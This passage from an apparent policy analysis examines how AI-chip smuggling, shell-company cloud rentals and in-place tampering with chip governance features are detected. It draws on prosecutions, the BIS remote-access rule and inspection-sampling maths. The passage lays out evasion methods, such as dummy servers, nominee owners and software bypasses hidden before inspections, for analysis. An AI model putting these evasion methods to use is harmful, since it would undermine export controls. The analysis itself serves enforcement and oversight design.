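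The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection on 19 December. A recording from the day before allegedly shows Sun and others at a warehouse, loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. The Justice Department does not say in its account whether the officials identified the dummies that day or what first led them to the buyer. It does say that surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

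A count checks whether the number of objects that look like servers matches the invoice. If the buyer is willing to make replicas, inspectors have almost no chance of exposing a diversion this way, however many boxes they count. Checking serial numbers adds little if the numbers are on stickers. Both visits also seem to have given the hosts time to prepare, which a surprise visit would not have done.

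Testing whether a few machines worked would have revealed more than counting them all. If every machine in a warehouse is a dummy, switching on any one of them is enough. If one in ten is a dummy, an inspector who picks 22 at random and tries to run them has a 90% chance of finding at least one, since 0.9^22 is about 0.1. Attestation would be a stronger test, because the chip would have to prove its identity with a key that a sticker can't supply. These tests need technicians, power and the authority to pick the machines, and they reveal little if the buyer can steer the inspector towards a few genuine servers.

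Sun has pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November 2026, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large.

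Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it said an independent review had found its current senior management unaware of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Press reports named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, but Alibaba denies receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

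### Sampling chips instead of counting them

Officials make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. BIS made about 1,000 in 2021 across all kinds of controlled exports. About 90% took place after shipment, and the rest before BIS granted a licence.

In 2023, CNAS proposed a different approach, in which exporters and owners would report every controlled chip to a registry. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips from the registry at random, and their owners would have to send them to a nearby American trade office at short notice. Staff there would read each chip's identity and check for tampering. A replica server would not help, since the official would have the chip itself, and the owner would have too little time to bring a smuggled chip back from China unnoticed.

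The number of inspections follows from the earlier formula for repeated risks. If N chips out of a stock of S are missing, n random picks all miss them with probability (1 − N/S)^n. (S here is the stock, not the sanction.) Setting that to 10% gives

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of 1 million, inspectors would need to check 229 chips at random for about a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Repeating the check every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. CNAS put the cost of a full programme at about $11 million a year, mostly for staff.

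The same 229 inspections are much less likely to catch smaller schemes, with only about a 20% chance of detecting a diversion of 1,000 chips. CNAS designed the programme to find out whether large-scale smuggling was happening, which doesn't require catching every smuggler. An individual smuggler could still lose far more than one chip in 2,000 if a missing chip led officials to check everything else the same owner had bought. The programme also misses unregistered chips, and the registry would rely on sellers to report their customers honestly.

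### What the prosecutions add up to

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) put the total value in four American cases at roughly $974 million, with $510 million for Super Micro, $300 million for Earthmade, $160 million for Hao Global and $3.89 million for Janford. Dennis noted that these figures measure different things. The Super Micro and Earthmade figures cover servers that prosecutors say were smuggled to China, the Hao Global figure includes chips that never left the United States, and the Janford figure is money that its operators received.

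The tally also omits two prosecutions. One concerns the Thai order that Nvidia and Super Micro reported. The other concerns Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals in California who, according to the Justice Department (2025), shipped chips to China through Malaysia. GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips* gives the value as tens of millions of dollars.

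| Case | Period | Value in the charges or plea | Reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Sept 2023 – Nov 2025 | $3.89m in wire transfers | 400 A100s (alleged) |
| Hao Global | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | $160m exported or attempted | About $50m |
| Super Micro | 2024 – 2025 | $2.5bn ordered | At least $510m (alleged) |
| Earthmade | 2023 – 2024 | Over $300m | Over $300m (alleged) |
| Thai order | May 2023 – Feb 2024 | $170m ordered | Orders fell through |
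| Geng and Yang | Oct 2022 – July 2025 | Tens of millions | Tens of millions (alleged) |

Across the four cases in the tally, about $860 million of hardware allegedly reached China, plus the 400 A100s. Across all six cases, the defendants ordered or tried to export more than $3.1 billion of hardware. The $974 million figure falls between these totals and measures neither.

None of the Justice Department's announcements includes the price a Chinese buyer paid per chip, so the premium for smuggled chips can't be calculated from them. In Earthmade's order, the alleged smuggler paid the manufacturer about $281,000 per server. That is about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, if each server held eight chips, as H100 servers commonly do.

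### Estimates of the whole flow

The first careful estimates of smuggling volume came before any of these cases. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, with a 95% range from 25 to 5,000. They expected about 5,500 in 2025, with a range from 150 to 200,000, if buyers linked to China tried to smuggle on a large scale and the United States added no new countermeasures.

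They reached that figure partly by simulating the scattered and concentrated schemes described earlier. The scattered scheme would bring in about 1,500 Nvidia chips in 2025, with a range extending up to 190,000, and the concentrated scheme about 14,000, with a range extending up to 210,000. They also named the ten most likely transit points, including Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, all of which later appeared in the prosecutions.

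The 2023 study's volume estimates have held up less well. Its central estimate for the concentrated scheme was 14,000 chips in a year. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China within about three weeks. At $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, those servers would hold roughly 10,000 to 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Aird had expected strict vetting of bulk buyers, but if the charges are right, a co-founder of the manufacturer helped the buyer get past it.

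CNAS researchers later estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, 140,000 chips would be worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The range is wide because so little smuggling can be observed, and analysts have to work from scattered reports of sales, court cases and assumptions about how often schemes succeed.

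### The share that is caught

Dividing $974 million by $5–7 billion gives 14% to 19%, but this is a poor estimate of p, partly because the dates don't match. The flow estimate covers 2024, while the Super Micro shipments, which make up more than half of the $974 million, date from spring 2025. Without them the share falls to between 7% and 9%, which still includes some conduct from 2023 and 2025.

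Uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled has a larger effect on the estimated share of smuggling that prosecutors have charged. At the low end of the CNAS range, 10,000 chips would be worth at most $500 million, so prosecutors would have charged more smuggling than took place. At 300,000 chips, the share would be between 6% and 9%. The estimate also depends heavily on one case. If the Super Micro investigation had failed, the total value charged would have halved, although the risk to every other smuggler would have been the same.

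Charges also lag behind conduct. A grand jury indicted Lui in September 2026 for shipments that allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, and more indictments for those years may follow. Some discoveries never lead to a charge, for example when a seller refuses a suspicious order or investigators lack the evidence to prosecute. The value of chips in charged cases therefore understates what authorities and chipmakers have discovered.

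The $974 million overstates what smugglers have lost, since most of the hardware had allegedly reached China before anyone was charged. Officers stopped hardware worth far less: about $100 million in the Houston case, according to the US attorney, and the two Tampa consignments. The Houston figure is 1% to 2% of a flow of $5–7 billion. A Chinese buyer who already has the chips and is beyond the reach of American courts may care only about that smaller share, while a broker living in California has to worry about the larger share that the $974 million represents.

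After Lui's arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. That is plainly true for Hsu, but less clear for the people in China who funded him. They wired more than $50 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips arrived. The small number of known cases doesn't show how common smuggling is, because few would come to light whether smuggling were rare or common but well hidden. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney whose office charged the Tampa group, told FOX 13 that he would be naive to call it an isolated incident.

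Random inspections would let BIS estimate the total number of missing chips. Suppose it sampled 500 chips from a registry of 1 million and five owners could not produce theirs. The best estimate would be 10,000 missing chips, with a 95% range of roughly 3,000 to 23,000. That range is wide, but far narrower than the published estimates for 2024. BIS could then compare the number of chips it had traced to smugglers with a total that didn't depend on which smugglers it had caught.

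## How rentals through shell companies are discovered

Someone who rents computing power through a shell company ships nothing, so the customs papers, labels and warehouse visits that exposed several smugglers are of little use in catching them. The chips enter a data centre lawfully, in Malaysia for example, and stay there while the customer uses them over the internet. An end-use check would find every server in place, a location check would pass, and attestation doesn't show who is paying to use a chip. The cloud provider holds most of the useful evidence, which is in customer and payment records.

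The provider can also cut a customer off without finding or seizing anything, but the customer loses little because they never owned the hardware. Suppose a front company rents 500 chips at $2,000 per chip per month, pays each month in advance, and faces a 20% chance each month that the provider discovers it and closes the account. If the people behind it move straight to another provider under a new name, they can expect 2.4 closures a year. Each closure costs them, on average, half a month's prepaid rent ($1,000 per chip), plus perhaps $5,000 for a new shell company ($10 per chip). Over the year, discovery adds about $2,400 to a rent of $24,000 per chip. A smuggler whose chip is seized loses its full value, perhaps $30,000 or more.

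The renter would lose more under a long contract with a large deposit. A closure during a training run also delays the work, although the renter can save copies of the unfinished model and resume elsewhere.

### Renting before November 2026

Until recently, most Chinese customers had no legal reason to hide when they rented compute. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were also about hardware. They applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered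 Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could apparently rent them from a Singaporean owner without one.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of the rise to data centres built to supply computing power to China. In the risk-adjusted cost, R = M + p(L + aS), S is zero for a lawful rental, and L is close to zero because the provider has no reason to close the account. R is then roughly M even if everybody knows who the customer is. So the rentals that became public in those years are almost no evidence of how easily an authority could find a customer who was trying to hide.

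BIS now disputes part of this history. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In November 2026 it wrote that this had always covered chips exported on behalf of such a company, including when the company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS advised anyone who had broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. A company that built a Malaysian data centre for one Chinese customer in 2024 may therefore have taken a legal risk without knowing it. Because p and S are the attacker's own estimates, the sanction could not have deterred attackers who didn't expect it.

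### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Its main provision is a new requirement that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

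A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold. The newer B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so 223 are enough. The limit is low, at under 1% of the capacity of the 100,000-chip clusters used for leading models. It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have bought every year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. The total appears to cover all the restricted companies that a data centre serves. If so, ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would together exceed it.

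BIS anticipated that providers might divide a large rental between sites, so it counts separate data centres as one if they share resources and workloads over a physical or digital connection. A customer who wanted 10,000 H100s would have to spread them over at least 14 unlinked sites to stay below the limit at each, and those sites could not then work together on one model. This is a serious obstacle to training a large model, but it matters much less to a company that wants to run many copies of a finished model, since the copies can work separately.

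The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter may need a licence if the data centre rents to a company outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

Much of the enforcement depends on know-your-customer checks, in which a business establishes who it is dealing with. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's own checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS already defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter gains little by avoiding awkward questions. An earlier Federal Register rule on licensed chip sales to China already required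 buyers there to screen for unauthorised remote users.

If a data centre begins serving restricted companies above the threshold after its chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this rule applies even to an operator who had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn their buyers about the rule, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

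Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they face future export restrictions. BIS applied this to providers of a "significant volume" of computing power without defining the phrase, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes more than 12 million TPP as a reasonable reading.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software. Inspectors would find this limit hard to check, because a chip ranking videos looks much like one training a language model unless somebody examines the software. Attestation might help if the provider and the customer both agreed to use it.

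The licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. To use the exemption for buyers with US headquarters, the supplier must file monthly reports. These must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article. The exemption doesn't cover the data-centre control. An American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

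The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A front company renting in Virginia may therefore face fewer questions than one renting in Kuala Lumpur.

A rental can meet the new threshold or the older 50% test without meeting both. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it uses 60% of the computing power but only about 9.5 million TPP, so the rental meets only the older test. If it rents 2,000 of 10,000, it uses 20% of the computing power and about 32 million TPP, so the rental meets only the new threshold.

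### How the rule changes the cost of renting

The largest change is in S, which was roughly zero for most rentals and is now substantial for some of the people involved. The licence duties apply to whoever ships, owns or operates the hardware. The customer has no licence to apply for, and a company in China is largely beyond the reach of American courts. The rule is more likely to affect the customer through M, because cautious providers turn customers away and the rest charge more for the risk.

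The threat of "future export restrictions" also affects providers unevenly. A cloud company that buys new chips every year could lose its business if BIS restricted its supply. The operator of a data centre built for one customer, with all its chips already installed, has much less to lose, at least until the chips need replacing.

Doubts about the rule's legal basis reduce S a little further. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not passed, so it is unclear whether BIS had the authority to impose every part of the rule. If a provider expects a sanction of $40,000 per chip but sees a one-in-four chance that a court will strike the rule down, the expected sanction falls to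 $30,000.

The rule raises *a*, the chance of attribution, by giving providers a reason to ask who ultimately owns a customer and to record the answer. An investigator who later finds a violation can start from that record. But the record contains what the customer chose to disclose, so it helps most against customers who disguised themselves poorly.

BIS can sometimes act without proving who a data centre's customers are. It can notify a company that particular chips need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that the data centre will use them for restricted customers. A provider can therefore lose its chip supply on suspicion, although the people renting from it through a front company lose only their account.

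The rule's effect on p is harder to judge. More people now have to ask questions, which should expose customers who rent under their own names or through an obvious subsidiary, but a well-hidden customer can give them all the same false answers. The rule barely changes L. Providers now have a reason to close accounts they would once have kept open, but the customer still loses only prepaid rent and some time.

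### Who can see a rental

Apart from the customer, the provider knows the most about a rental. It has the contract, the bills, the number of chips in use and usually the internet addresses from which people connect. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the questions a provider now has to answer, including who signed the contract, who benefits from the computing, where the ultimate parent company is headquartered and whether an intermediary stands between them. The provider also has the least reason to look closely, because the customer is paying it. But a provider that regularly buys more chips has to satisfy its suppliers, which gives it some reason to be careful.

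A chip seller used to know only the data centre that bought the chips. Under the new rule it must also learn about the data centre's customers, but this information is most reliable at the time of sale. If a customer signs up two years later, the data centre will have a record of them, but the seller will learn about them only if it asks again, most likely when the data centre places another order.

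A front company's bank can see money arrive from China and leave soon afterwards for a cloud provider, much as the banks of Hao Global and Janford could see transfers from China. But cloud bills are ordinary expenses, and the bank would find them odd only if it knew that the company had no staff or products of its own. BIS's new due-diligence duties apply to data centres, foundries and chip exporters, not to banks.

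Customs officers see chips arrive but not what happens to them afterwards. Total import figures are still useful, because a country that imports far more AI chips than its own companies could use is probably serving foreign customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

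Electricity use shows whether the chips are there and running, but not who is renting them. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so a rental of 758, just over the threshold, would draw about 530 kilowatts, or roughly 1 megawatt including the rest of the servers and the cooling. BIS guidance from May 2025 suggested that exporters look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and the rental would be only about a tenth of the load at a site of that size. Power data is more useful for detecting smuggling. A data centre that has declared 7,000 H100s but uses 1 megawatt has probably not switched most of them on, or no longer has them.

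Large rentals are harder to hide than small ones because there are few of them and they take years to plan. According to a New York Times report summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, a Malaysian data centre called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and is expected to supply a Chinese technology company. A reporter can discover an arrangement that large, but a front company renting 800 of a provider's tens of thousands of chips is unlikely to attract the same attention.

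### When the owner's name is false

All of these observers have trouble detecting hidden ownership. For example, a Chinese company might pay a resident of Singapore to hold all the shares in a local company and follow its instructions under a private agreement. The company register lists the resident as the shareholder. The provider checks the register, questions the customer, and files the answers. The chip seller collects that file and finds nothing wrong. The rental is a violation because BIS's wording covers control as well as ownership, but neither the provider nor the chip seller has the private agreement that proves control.

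Additional checks help less when they rely on the same documents. If the provider, the chip seller and a BIS licensing officer each had an independent 20% chance of noticing the front, the chance that at least one would notice would be 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. If all three read the same register, the chance would stay close to 20%. To do better, someone has to check different evidence, such as where the company's money comes from, whether it employs anyone, or who actually logs in.

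Ownership also matters for blacklisted companies, but the US has been slower to act there. In 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a further extension. The remote-access rule partly fills this gap for large rentals, because it depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered rather than on whether the company is listed. It doesn't help if nobody has identified the parent.

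### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, is the subject of the best-known investigation of a cloud provider under the chip controls. The Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline of the case in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce began the inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring picked up what it considered suspicious activity and possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and by June Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list.

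BIS agents also visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June and interviewed its chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against the company or the former chief executive. Megaspeed said it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

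The departments' stated concern was diversion, meaning that chips may have left the data centres for China. Renting the same chips to Chinese customers would have been largely lawful at the time, at least as most of the industry understood the rules. The case therefore provides little evidence about p for a hidden rental, but it shows how the two routes can overlap. A company that rents out computing power has a good reason to import thousands of chips. An inspector has to establish both that the chips are still there and who is using them, and counting the servers only establishes the first.

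Nvidia could put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list without going to court, and it did so well over a year before the government publicly confirmed its investigation. How well the listing worked is disputed. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the government was approving shipments to a company it was investigating. If the Times is right and Nvidia had no such permission, the listing failed to stop sales to Megaspeed's subsidiary.

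Tom's Hardware also cites an October 2025 investigation alleging that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China by importing and re-exporting them. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. Comparing import and export records can support such an allegation because the chips would have crossed a border twice. These records would not reveal a rental, so to find one, investigators would need Megaspeed's customer contracts and the identities of the people behind each customer.

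The inquiry had been running for about two years when the government described it in public. A smuggler's chips would still be somewhat useful after two years, so the smuggler would lose something of value if they were seized. A customer who had rented chips for a single training run would have finished long before, leaving only the model to seize.

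## How tampering with a chip in place could be discovered

An owner who tampers with governed chips on their own premises does not need a cloud account, as a hidden renter does, or a courier, as a smuggler does. The chips stay at the approved address, so customs officers have nothing to examine. They also stay with the registered owner, so no seller or bank handles a suspicious transaction and no new tenant signs a contract. An official who checks serial numbers will find every chip present.

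Electricity use might reveal tampering. If a usage licence limited 10,000 H100s to half their capacity, bypassing it could raise their power draw from around 3.5 megawatts towards 7. The utility company would see the increase, but the owner could attribute it to other equipment. If the disabled feature had instead limited which other chips the H100s could work with, their power draw might hardly change.

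Someone who smuggles a chip first and alters it later runs both risks:

p = 1 − (1 − chance that the smuggling is discovered) × (1 − chance that the alteration is discovered)

If smuggling a chip carries a 20% risk of detection and altering it carries 5%, doing both carries a 24% risk, compared with 5% for an owner who alters the chip where it is. Alteration may be less risky after smuggling because no inspector will visit, but the total would still be at least 20%. The smuggler also has to pay for both moving and altering the chip. Without inspections, tamper-evident seals are useless, so a smuggled chip's protection depends on hardware that resists alteration or disables itself.

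None of the American prosecutions described earlier concerns an altered governing feature. The closest is the Super Micro case, where the defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers without altering the chips. The technical studies, legislation and press reports on location checks discussed below don't describe a case either. The lack of cases is weak evidence about p, because hardly any AI accelerators yet have a built-in limit worth defeating. Any estimate of p therefore has to start from the traces that an alteration would leave.

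### Traces of an alteration

If governed chips report regularly to a server, the reports form a history that can be checked for unusual patterns. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests looking more closely at chips that never report, suddenly stop reporting, or give an impossible position, such as the middle of an ocean. Physically altering a chip would probably require switching it off for a while, and one missed report looks like maintenance. But if an owner altered 1,000 chips at 20 a day, every chip would have one gap, and the gaps would follow one another for 50 days. An analyst could find that pattern in the combined history of all the chips, but not in the record of any single chip.

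A slower reply can also be a sign of tampering. If a chip has always answered a nearby server in 4 milliseconds and now takes 9, it may have been moved, or something new may sit between it and the network. IAPS notes that changes in a data centre's connections can have the same effect, so a slower reply justifies little more than asking the owner about it.

Attestation should reveal altered firmware, because the chip's signed report would no longer match the approved version. A change to circuits that the report doesn't cover could go unnoticed. Researchers have also broken some attestation schemes, so a valid report is good evidence of an unaltered chip but not proof.

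A broken seal or enclosure is harder to explain away, but someone has to inspect the site to find it. If inspectors visit a site every two years and the owner alters the chips at a random time, the alteration goes unseen for a year on average, long enough to finish a training run. Tamper-responsive hardware can give an earlier warning, because a failed attempt disables the chip and it stops reporting.

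Tampering could also be discovered when chips fail, because owners normally return failed chips to the manufacturer. Suppose 3% of chips fail each year, so a site with 10,000 chips returns about 300. If the owner has altered a tenth of the chips and these fail at the same rate, the manufacturer's technicians would find tampering in about 30 of the 300. The owner could hold those back and return the other 270 without raising suspicion. An owner who had altered every chip would have to return none and buy replacements at full price, and a manufacturer that tracked its customers' returns might well notice.

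Technicians and engineers inside the company may notice more than any outsider, and physical alteration needs more of these staff. If each chip took four hours of skilled work, altering 10,000 chips would occupy about 20 people for a year. If each of them had a 2% chance of talking to an authority that year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With a team of three, it would be about 6%. Congress is considering a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report export violations. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* predicts that these rewards would deter smugglers further, and they could also encourage a data-centre technician to come forward.

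### What a location check measures

IAPS compared three ways of locating a chip. Satellite positioning is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and it may not work inside a data centre. A chip could instead report which mobile masts or wifi routers are nearby, which is accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities but relies on insecure public networks. Timing a signal between the chip and servers at known places is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. IAPS still preferred the timing method because it is much harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

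The method can work well for the narrow question of whether a chip is where its exporter says it is. Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted server in that city times its replies. By the formula given earlier, a reply after 8 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,200 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is well over 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't in China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in Shenzhen or nearby on a congested line. IAPS calls this the anti-smuggling problem. It is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and IAPS thought chipmakers should probably add a solution as soon as possible.

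Checking a chip's location by its response time is less reliable near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in less than a millisecond to rule out a position across the border, which leaves almost no time to compute its signature. In such places, officials would have to rely on inspections or accept an inconclusive result.

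An owner who interferes with the timing can easily slow a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Delay can therefore only enlarge the area where the chip might be, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats a suspiciously wide area as a warning sign in itself. This protection is weaker if the servers convert delays into distances using typical internet speeds. IAPS warns that an unusually direct private line could beat those speeds and make a distant chip look close. Using the speed of light instead avoids this error but gives wider areas.

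The location check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract the key. The check would then show the key's location, which might not be the chip's. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but nobody has shown that the method works across thousands of chips or against an owner trying to fool it.

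A chip tampered with in place would pass even a perfect location check, because it is still where it should be. The check would not show who is using the chip or whether its usage limit still works. It also fails while a chip is switched off. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timing gives little information during shipping and warehousing, when most smugglers would move the goods.

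If a location check is the only governing feature on a chip, the owner gains from defeating it only if the chip will leave its declared address. In that case, the owner also needs a smuggler.

### Work on every chip, or a program to copy

How easily an alteration can be discovered depends on whether someone has to work on each chip by hand. *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, separates changes to the board from changes to the silicon inside a chip. Features on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, so altering a board is cheaper and needs simpler tools. Careful design can defeat much board tampering. If the chips authenticate one another and encrypt the data passing between them, an attacker gains little by interfering with the wires and has to attack the silicon.

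The review describes how Microsoft applied this reasoning to the Xbox One. The console's designers treated every exposed pin on the board as a possible weakness but did not worry about attacks inside the chip, because these cost more than several video games. The same argument is much less reassuring for an AI accelerator worth $30,000.

Chip-level work would be slow, would probably spoil some chips, and might leave marks that an inspector could find. It would also take chips offline and require skilled staff, so it would leave several of the traces described above.

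A software bypass could avoid nearly all of these. Once it is written, a handful of people can copy it to 10,000 chips as easily as to ten, without opening the enclosures. The owner might even restore the approved software before an announced visit and leave nothing to find. O'Gara and colleagues call for protection against non-intrusive as well as physical attacks, and a stronger enclosure helps only against the physical ones.

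A software bypass can stop working after an update. If the chipmaker fixes the vulnerability in new firmware, and chips must attest that they are running it, the owner has to either update and lose the bypass or keep running old firmware, which would be visible. The chipmaker may also learn of a bypass that many people share, since a single bypassed chip could be enough to reveal how it works. The chipmaker would then know what to fix, but not who else had used the bypass.

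The chance of discovery, p, depends on the kind of tampering. For physical alteration, p grows with the number of chips, because more chips mean more gaps, failures and workers. For a software bypass, p may hardly grow and depends mostly on attestation.

### Opening a random sample

Inspectors can look for physical alteration without opening every chip. If K of the N chips at a site are altered and inspectors open n at random, the chance that they open at least one altered chip is

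1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − K/N)^n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation on the right is the formula used earlier for missing chips, and it is accurate when the sample is a small part of the total.

At a site with 10,000 chips, opening 30 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip if the owner has altered 1,000 of them (10%). If the owner has altered only 100 (1%), the chance is about 26%, and raising it to 90% would take about 229 inspections.

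The chance of detection depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the size of the site. This favours large owners. Someone who wants 1,000 ungoverned chips would have to alter 10% of a 10,000-chip site but only 1% of a 100,000-chip site, where the same 30 inspections would probably miss them. To get equal protection against a scheme of a given size, a regulator has to open about ten times as many chips at a site ten times as large.

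Inspectors also need to sample chips from many servers, because an owner may alter all eight chips in a typical server at once. In that case, opening 30 chips from only four servers would give inspectors about four independent picks, and their chance of finding tampering that affects 1% of chips would fall from 26% to about 4%.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves, that the owner cannot swap altered chips for unaltered ones beforehand, and that an inspector who opens an altered chip recognises the alteration. The thousands of dummies allegedly kept in the Super Micro warehouse show how badly the first two assumptions can fail. Attestation and surprise visits would help with tampering inspections, as they would have helped at the warehouse.

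Recognising an altered chip is the harder problem. Cameras can show changed markings or parts, and X-rays can show connections hidden inside a board. Harrison and colleagues found that such inspections usually need an untampered reference for comparison, because ordinary units differ from one another. Researchers have rarely measured how much disturbance a realistic attack causes or how reliably a given method detects it. They usually report which test cases a method caught, and different groups use different cases, so nobody has a good estimate of r, the chance that an inspector recognises an altered chip.

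If r applies independently to each chip, the share of altered chips in the formula becomes r × K/N:

| Chance of recognising an altered chip (r) | 30 opened, 10% altered | 30 opened, 1% altered | 229 opened, 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 26% | 90% |
| 50% | 79% | 14% | 68% |
| 10% | 26% | 3% | 20% |

Assuming that the test succeeds or fails independently on each altered chip probably overstates the chance of detection. An owner who uses one technique on every altered chip will tend to be caught on all of them or on none. If the inspectors' test has an even chance of working against that technique, opening 30 chips at a site with 10% altered gives a 48% chance of detection (0.5 × 96%), instead of the 79% calculated under independence. Opening more chips cannot raise that chance above 50%, so beyond a certain point a second kind of test helps more than a larger sample.

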